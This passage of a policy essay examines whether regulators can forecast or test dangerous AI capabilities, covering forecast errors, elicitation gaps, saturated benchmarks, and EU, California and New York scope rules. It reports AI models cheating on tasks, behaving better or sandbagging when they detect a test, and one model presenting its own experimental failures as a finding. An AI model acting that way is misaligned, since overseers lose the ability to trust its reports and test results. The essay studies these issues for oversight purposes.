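Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters, among other things. On some tasks the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even with continuous scores. Suppose two models out of ten score 90 per cent and the other eight score 10. Their average is 26 per cent, a score that none of them got. As the models grow, the share in the successful group rises smoothly, but any one model can still appear to acquire the ability suddenly.

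*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) explains a similar effect by what happens inside a model during training. The experiments used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when the model learned which earlier parts of a text to use for the task. Frontier models are much larger, and a developer is unlikely to repeat its most expensive training run ten times to compare seeds. If the effect persists at that scale, an authority with even a very good theory could predict only the probability that a particular model has an ability.

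Measuring loss instead of size or compute does not remove the problem either. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with the same perplexity that differed greatly in their emergent behaviour.

Results on a recent cybersecurity test jumped in the way that worries regulators. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results from the hardest cyber range run by AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. On this range, a model has to attack a well-defended corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 points on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. On a test with the slope that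 Epoch AI assigns to the ARC-AGI puzzles, a four-point difference can raise the expected score by at most 21 percentage points. Scores on an attack with many steps could easily rise much more steeply, so an authority that watched only the index would have had little warning.

### Apollo's forecasts and what happened

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues, in a project with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, predicted the best scores in January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents. Their forecasts can now be checked. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from GitHub, Cybench of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of a human expert.

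They first extended the trend in models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Then they used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. When they tested this method on past results, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points. They made one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best published scaffolds, except on RE-Bench, where they had no results with strong elicitation.

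| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 by the end of 2025 |

The outcomes for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The Cybench figure is for single attempts at the 35 challenges Anthropic runs, which are only part of the benchmark, so the comparison is approximate.

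The forecast for the best software agents was 6 points too high, well within the method's usual error, but the one for Cybench was 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 90 per cent on Cybench around December 2026, and April 2026 at the earliest. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic used by February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. On RE-Bench, models passed the expert level about a year before the central forecast of December 2026. That was within the predicted range of August 2025 to May 2033, but this range is too wide to plan around.

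Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted them almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models. This can explain why the forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not why they were too high on SWE-bench Verified. Human forecasters did better on RE-Bench, with a median forecast of 1.1, and about as badly on SWE-bench Verified, with 88 per cent. They also underestimated Cybench, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

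Some of the forecast error probably comes from how well testers elicited the models' abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. That 29-point difference is larger than any of the errors in the forecasts for the best scaffolds. On Cybench, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, and Pimpale and colleagues suspected that people had put far less effort into eliciting models' best performance there. If so, the curve began from scores that were too low. The same could easily happen with other dangerous abilities, because companies have less commercial reason to elicit them than to improve software repair.

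### High scores and failed tasks

Epoch AI has also compared its index with work that its own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements. Their index scores were also close, so the index would have predicted their relative performance well.

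A model's score on a capability index can be a poor guide to whether it can do a job. When earlier models attempted Epoch AI's tasks, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

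One likely reason is that benchmarks favour tasks with easily graded answers, while real work also takes judgment. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra planned a small experiment but gave the models in it too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark of short problems with known answers would not have revealed this mistake.

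The October test had only 11 tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206, from fields including law, biology and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. Lee reports a similar profile for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which led Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 points to 167. "Real work" covers many abilities, and the model with the best overall score may not be the best at the ability that matters.

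A model can succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Testing only Chrome would have made the model seem much less dangerous.

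For a specific danger, an authority can reasonably use a general score to decide which models to test first. It could also impose provisional duties when a model scores high, while it waits for the test results. It should not clear a model based on a curve that predicts failure, unless the model is far too weak for the task. Relying on the Cybench forecast would have led to that error.

### Abilities nobody has listed

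Researchers cannot check a prediction about an unlisted ability in the same way, because they have no task on which to compare the forecast with the result. How often sudden gains occur on measured tasks is a weak guide to how often they occur on unmeasured ones, because people choose benchmarks that are useful, popular or easy to grade, and these are a poor sample of everything a model might do.

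Epoch AI reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a hard strategy video game, to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. Researchers saw this improvement because they decided to test models on that game. Models may have improved as quickly at other activities that nobody measures.

Past progress supports a general expectation that stronger models will have more unnoticed abilities, some of them important. That is a good reason to spend more on open-ended searching when a model is well ahead of its predecessors. But neither this expectation nor Pachocki's window of loss values would justify an authority in telling a company that its model has some unspecified dangerous ability.

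## Can testing show that a model lacks an ability?

An authority that will not clear a model based on a forecast has to test it. Tests are very good at showing that a model has an ability, but less good at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into that network, even if it fails on later attempts. When a model fails, someone with a better combination of prompts, tools and spending limits might still get it to succeed.

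Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat and automatic marking can be too lenient. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems that passed the benchmark's checks. But an evaluator can usually settle such doubts by examining the successful run. An evaluator can see where the model went wrong from the record of a failed run, but can't tell whether better help would have prevented the failure.

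Testing cannot rule out that a model would succeed with some untried prompt. Evaluators can test a narrower claim, for example that people who spend up to $10,000 on a task will get the model to succeed in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. When tests are the only evidence, saying that a model lacks an ability cannot mean much more than a limited claim of this kind.

### A thousand failures

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An evaluator who has seen *n* failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a run of failures would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5 per cent, the limit is where

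(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

When a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate. A model with a higher rate would fail *n* times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

After 1,000 failures, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 0.3 per cent. If that is the true rate, another 1,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success, and 10,000 users who each try once will succeed about 30 times. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 failures, which would cost $15 million for a single task at an assumed $50 per attempt.

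A bound of 0.3 per cent on the success rate is more reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity, because successes are harder to recognise in biology. A hacker can run each attack to see whether it works, so a computer can make a thousand attempts and keep any that succeed. Someone who asks a thousand times for a difficult laboratory procedure has no easy way to tell which of the answers are right.

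The calculation relies on assumptions that real tests rarely meet. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. It also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones, that the marking is correct, and that the evaluator's prompts and tools are as good as any user's.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much an agent's success can vary from task to task. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. Six failures on one task put the upper bound on the agent's success rate for that task at 39 per cent (the 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few attempts). Further failures would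 lower that bound but reveal little about how the agent would do on other tasks.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks 50 times each and sees 1,000 failures. If the model either always solves a given task or never does, repeat runs add no information, and the evaluator has only 20 observations. The upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can solve is then about 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

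More tasks would fix that problem, but no number of tasks or attempts can make up for bad tools, because a model whose scaffold cannot do the job will fail every time.

### When evaluators do not get the best out of a model

The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators get a model to do and what it can do. For example, an evaluator who had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with only the simple scaffold would have missed nearly half of the problems the model could solve.

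A little extra training can have a larger proportional effect. In an April 2026 experiment, METR briefly trained four reasoning models to follow instructions about how to write out their reasoning. Their average score on tasks unlike those in the training rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. This ability matters to evaluators because they read models' reasoning to monitor them. Testing the models only before this training would have found about a third of the ability they showed after it.

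Each of these figures compares one level of effort with a higher one. The full gap could be larger, because nobody knows what the best possible method would have achieved.

Evaluators also have little time. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, then starts about 1,000 runs, checks whether the model had enough tokens, and has people review the runs that look like cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, which is often all a company leaves between training and release. A user who wants to misuse the model can keep trying for as long as it is available.

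### Running out of hard tests

A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails a good part of the test. METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths, then taking the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to determine that length.

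In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. For a short time, this considerably narrowed the uncertainty about the best models. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the larger suite nearly saturated. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval that reached 60 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

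Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the top of the company's automated tests for whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, so those tests could not show that it lacked this ability. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers to conclude that the model could not do the job. The researchers may well have been right, but their opinions are much harder for an outsider to check than a failed test.

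In November METR published results from new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

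A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. If that rate continued, the leading horizon in November 2027 would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing two people on each of 40 tasks of that length would take 21,600 hours of paid, skilled work, more than ten years for one person. Evaluators can have experts estimate the times instead, as METR already does for some tasks, but the resulting limit would be less certain.

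A model's measured time horizon is already fairly uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were all off by as much as individual people differ. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. An authority can learn from such data how fast models are improving, but a model's measured horizon on a particular day could be off by about four months of progress.

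Some of METR's new tasks still expose limits. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are good evidence that the models lack some of the judgement that research takes. They give little reason to think that models are also limited at cyberattacks, where a computer can check the result and a model can learn from many attempts. Open-ended tasks such as designing evaluations are also slow to test, because people have to grade the work and may disagree about the result.

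### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test a poor guide to its tendencies. It may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and this makes the test a poor guide to what it can do. The evidence that models behave better when they detect a test is much stronger than the evidence that they sandbag.

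Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools for reading a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the auditors' judge model classified 43 per cent of the transcripts as cases where awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. The share was 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

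Another experiment did measure an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison.

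*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a difference in the opposite direction. All six models it examined did worse in safety tests than when making comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective changed the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective changed them substantially in the other direction. Knowing the objective may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured.

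A model's guess about a test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested, and models are getting better at guessing. In November 2026, METR described a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor that covered 19 tests of alignment (how models tend to behave) and 36 tests of capability. Newer models were better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

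*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models performed less well when a test appeared to be about safety than when it appeared to be about capability, but gives no figure for the size of the effect. Such a difference could affect designation. METR looked for deliberate underperformance by GPT-5 in 2025 and thought it unlikely, partly because an AI review of the model's reasoning found no sign of it (*Progress Report June-August 2025*). It is still largely unknown whether current models underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, and by how much.

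Failed tests keep lowering the probability that a model has an ability only if different tests have different weaknesses. Suppose one in five models with the ability would fail every test the evaluators know how to run, because of poor elicitation or because the model recognises the tests. An authority that initially puts the probability at 30 per cent could then never lower it below about 8 per cent, however many tests the model fails. If only one in twenty would fail every test, this minimum is about 2 per cent. To clear a model at a 5 per cent threshold, evaluators would need some reason to think that few capable models would fail all their tests, and more tests of the same kind cannot provide one.

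### When safety depends on limited ability

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

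Measuring a model's ability matters much more when evaluators cannot vouch for its tendencies or its safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause it, would try to, and gets past the safeguards, and that each of these independently has a 10 per cent probability. The combined probability is 1 in 1,000. If evaluators cannot vouch for the tendencies or the safeguards, they have to assume that both would fail, and the probability is 1 in 10. If the true probability that the model is able is 20 per cent instead of 10, the risk rises by 1 in 1,000 in the first case and by 1 in 10, a hundred times as much, in the second.

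Limited ability also offers less protection with each new generation of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", the skills needed to act without detection. But the limitations it lists are that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, that they may change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it seems.

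Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. The reviewers' agreement gives the company's conclusions some support, but they had no opportunity to test the models' abilities themselves.

### What evaluators can do

Because measurements may be too low, evaluators can add a safety margin and clear a model only if it scores well below the dangerous level. Suppose an authority is concerned about models that can complete 200-hour tasks, and it retests every three months. At the rate of growth METR found, the horizon could increase by a factor of 1.8 between tests. Errors in timing the tasks could make the measured horizon too low by a factor of 2.3, and better elicitation might raise it by a factor of 2, though that is a guess. These multiply to about 8, so the authority would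 clear only models with a measured horizon below about 24 hours. This limit is cautious because it allows for all three at once. Most models would still pass, but the best public models, with horizons of up to 27 hours, would not.

The size of a margin also depends on the unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty increases more regularly with task length, so this mainly affects margins for weak models.

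Better elicitation makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, especially if evaluators record how performance changes with spending. If the success rate is still rising when the money runs out, the result reflects the budget more than the model's limits. If a tenfold increase in spending, several scaffolds and some training on the task have made no difference, the model has probably reached its limit for now. Evaluators can also make tests more like ordinary use, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among the company's methods, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use.

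Much of this requires access that only the developer can give. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team in October 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part earlier that year.

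METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but this deeper access led it to think it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An authority that cared about that threshold would have had good reason not to clear those models.

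Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In September, Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" was premature, because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Tests of ability are more developed, but even an evaluator with full access needs to know what result would count against the company.

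Testing can continue after release, when evaluators have new scaffolds, harder tasks and the experience of many users. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said its confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a dramatic new ability.

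Public use covers far more situations than any test suite, but nobody scores the results. A few weeks without reported problems are reasonable evidence that a model lacks an ability that would cause obvious trouble in ordinary use, but weak evidence that it lacks one that a few people might use in secret. Retesting after release comes too late for an open-weight model, and it isn't guaranteed even for a closed one. METR says that it has limited capacity and skips some releases. After its May update, it had still not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

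## What each answer means for the design of rules

An authority has to apply its rule using the evidence available at the time. Its choice of what to measure therefore affects when it can act, who has to produce the evidence, how mistakes can be corrected, and how easily a company can get around the rule. An official might accept that a capability index tracks ability better than training compute does and still prefer compute, because the developer knows how much compute the model will use before it exists.

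| Basis of the rule | Earliest it can act | Who holds the evidence | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The developer, with chip suppliers as a check | Get more ability from each operation |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | The developer | Raise the measured loss |
| Capability index | After post-training | Anyone who can run the model | Underperform on the benchmarks |
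| Test of a dangerous ability | Weeks or months after training | Evaluators, with the developer's help | Put little effort into elicitation |
| Number of users | After release | Companies that host the model | Spread users over several versions |
| Size of the developer | Before training | The company's accountants | Move the model into a smaller company |

How errors get corrected depends mostly on who notices them. If a rule wrongly covers a company's model, the company knows at once, pays for the extra duties and will probably object. When a rule wrongly leaves out a model, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk usually don't know. A right to object therefore corrects only the first kind of error. Finding the models that were left out takes someone whose job is to look for them, such as the AI Act's scientific panel.

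The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. An inconclusive test leaves a model out of the class if the authority has to show that the model has an ability, but keeps it in if the developer has to show that the model lacks it. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily accepted the developer's burden for some dangers. The EU imposes a version of it by law, but only on models above the compute threshold.

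### The procedure in Article 52

The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out how a model enters and leaves the Act's systemic-risk class. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact capabilities condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before they start a large training run. A developer that settles on a run of 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 1 March has until 15 March to notify, even if training begins in June. It gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how it estimated it. A developer whose estimate falls below 10<sup>25</sup> must keep monitoring the model's total compute throughout the model's life.

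The provider can object in the same notification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must produce the evidence, and the Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Since the model may not exist yet, the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, as well as results already achieved. The compute-based presumption and the provider's rebuttal may therefore both rest on estimates of the model's capabilities.

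A provider that objects must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission plans to reject the provider's arguments, the provider can read a draft of the decision, respond to it and inspect the file. If the Commission does reject them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

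The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. If the provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine. If the Commission instead concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and adds that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them.

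Once six months have passed since a designation under Annex XIII, the provider may ask for a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by about 15.5 points a year, or nearly 8 points in six months, so a provider could plausibly argue that rival models were now well ahead of its own.

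Article 52 offers no such reassessment to a provider whose model entered the class by crossing the compute threshold. That provider can contest the classification only when it submits its notification. A model that was among the best in 2025 therefore has no obvious way to leave the class in 2027, although the Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that changes as the most advanced models improve.

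The procedure has a larger gap for capable models trained with little compute. A developer could owe the duties that apply to the systemic-risk class without having to tell the European Commission that its model exists. Article 52 ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, regardless of how the model acquired them, but the Commission's guidelines narrow this considerably. Until the Commission adopts further thresholds or benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only if the model's training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or if the provider has modified someone else's high-impact model using more than a third of the original training compute. Yet under the same guidelines, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider then owes all the duties.

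The European Commission probably chose this reading because a company can check whether it has crossed a numerical threshold, while no official test exists for whether a model matches "the most advanced models". The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Relying on the guidelines therefore protects a company fairly well against enforcement by the Commission, but less well against an adverse court ruling.

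The evidence also depends on companies' decisions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still partly define what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they are not required to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help in a dispute under Article 52, where a low benchmark score could mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator stopped testing early.

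### Whether high capability is enough

Lawyers disagree about what the Commission must establish before a model counts as one with systemic risk. Read literally, Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, and nobody has to show that it is dangerous. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. They point out that the literal reading would include any model among the most advanced, even one that could not cause systemic harm because, say, its guardrails were near-perfect.

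The Act's wording favours the literal reading for entry into the class. Under Recital 111, a general-purpose model should be considered to present systemic risks "if it has high-impact capabilities". Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", which would make little sense if a model had to present such risks to meet the requirement. But risk still matters under Article 52, because a provider can take its model out of the class by proving that it presents no systemic risks.

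The practical disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission must show that a capable model presents a systemic risk, so doubt about the danger favours the company. If the literal reading is right, the company must show that its model presents no such risk, so doubt favours classification. When a model's biology test results are ambiguous, the burden of proof could decide whether it is classified as systemic-risk.

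Their example of near-perfect guardrails is the one ground the Commission has expressly ruled out. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and the provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate those risks.

The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of that word. If the *category* of risk must be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models, help with biological weapons qualifies when a new model gives attackers much more help than an old one would. If the risk need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models share them, large-scale discrimination could also qualify.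 They would prefer this last and broadest meaning but think the second is the law as it stands.

Under the second meaning, a risk that is high in absolute terms does not count as systemic if older models pose it to about the same degree. The providers of two equally dangerous models could therefore each avoid the duties by citing the other's model, as they could under an uplift test that compares a new model with an existing one. Hacker and colleagues would solve this by separating two questions that the Act combines: what a systemic risk is, and which providers should carry the duties. Legislators could then limit the duties by compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size for practical reasons, without implying that every other model is safe.

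### California and New York

California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no designation procedure. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

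California's law uses compute to decide which models it covers and leaves direct assessment of them to the companies. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model by the time it is released, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law defines these risks as things a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its models against them.

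A company over the threshold has no way to argue that its model is mediocre. That is tolerable because most of the duties consist of writing and publishing documents. Models that the threshold wrongly leaves out are a bigger problem. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. Legislators anticipated this gap in a finding that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

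The gap may already affect the most capable models. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Kaplan disclosed, most of them are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models. It encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving their other models.

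New York's original bill covered models that had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Because a model had to pass both tests, the cost test could only reduce the number of models covered, and would have reduced it further as computation became cheaper. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed amendments that align the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million, the same as in California (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

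New York adds a register. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. The state's Department of Financial Services enforces the law and has broad power to make rules under it. Companies still make the initial decision about whether they qualify as large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises them to start with that assessment.

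### Company size in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed a scope rule in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic says the rule covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but the rule contains no capability test. It applies to developers that build models requiring more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

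The spending test improves on California's definition of a large developer, since a well-funded start-up could train frontier models for years before it had much revenue. But a company must meet the compute condition as well as one of the financial conditions, so the financial conditions can only exclude developers, not bring in those that fail the compute condition. Requiring a developer to meet both tests reduces false alarms but misses more models, while requiring only one of the two does the opposite.

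Another provision would require a developer within the scope to publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. The report would cover all the models the developer serves to outside customers, along with any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, so a company with one model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to report on its efficient smaller models too. This is a sensible way to use a compute threshold, because a developer that has trained one very large model probably has the staff and methods to build a smaller model that is dangerous.

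A legislator could also use company size alone, without knowing anything about capability. A company knows its revenue and spending before it trains anything, auditors already check the accounts, and counting affiliates, as California does, makes it pointless to move a model into a small subsidiary. But a small company with a dangerous model would escape the rules completely. Hacker and colleagues accept size as a way to spare small firms a disproportionate burden, as long as nobody mistakes it for evidence about risk.

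### Export controls and voluntary access

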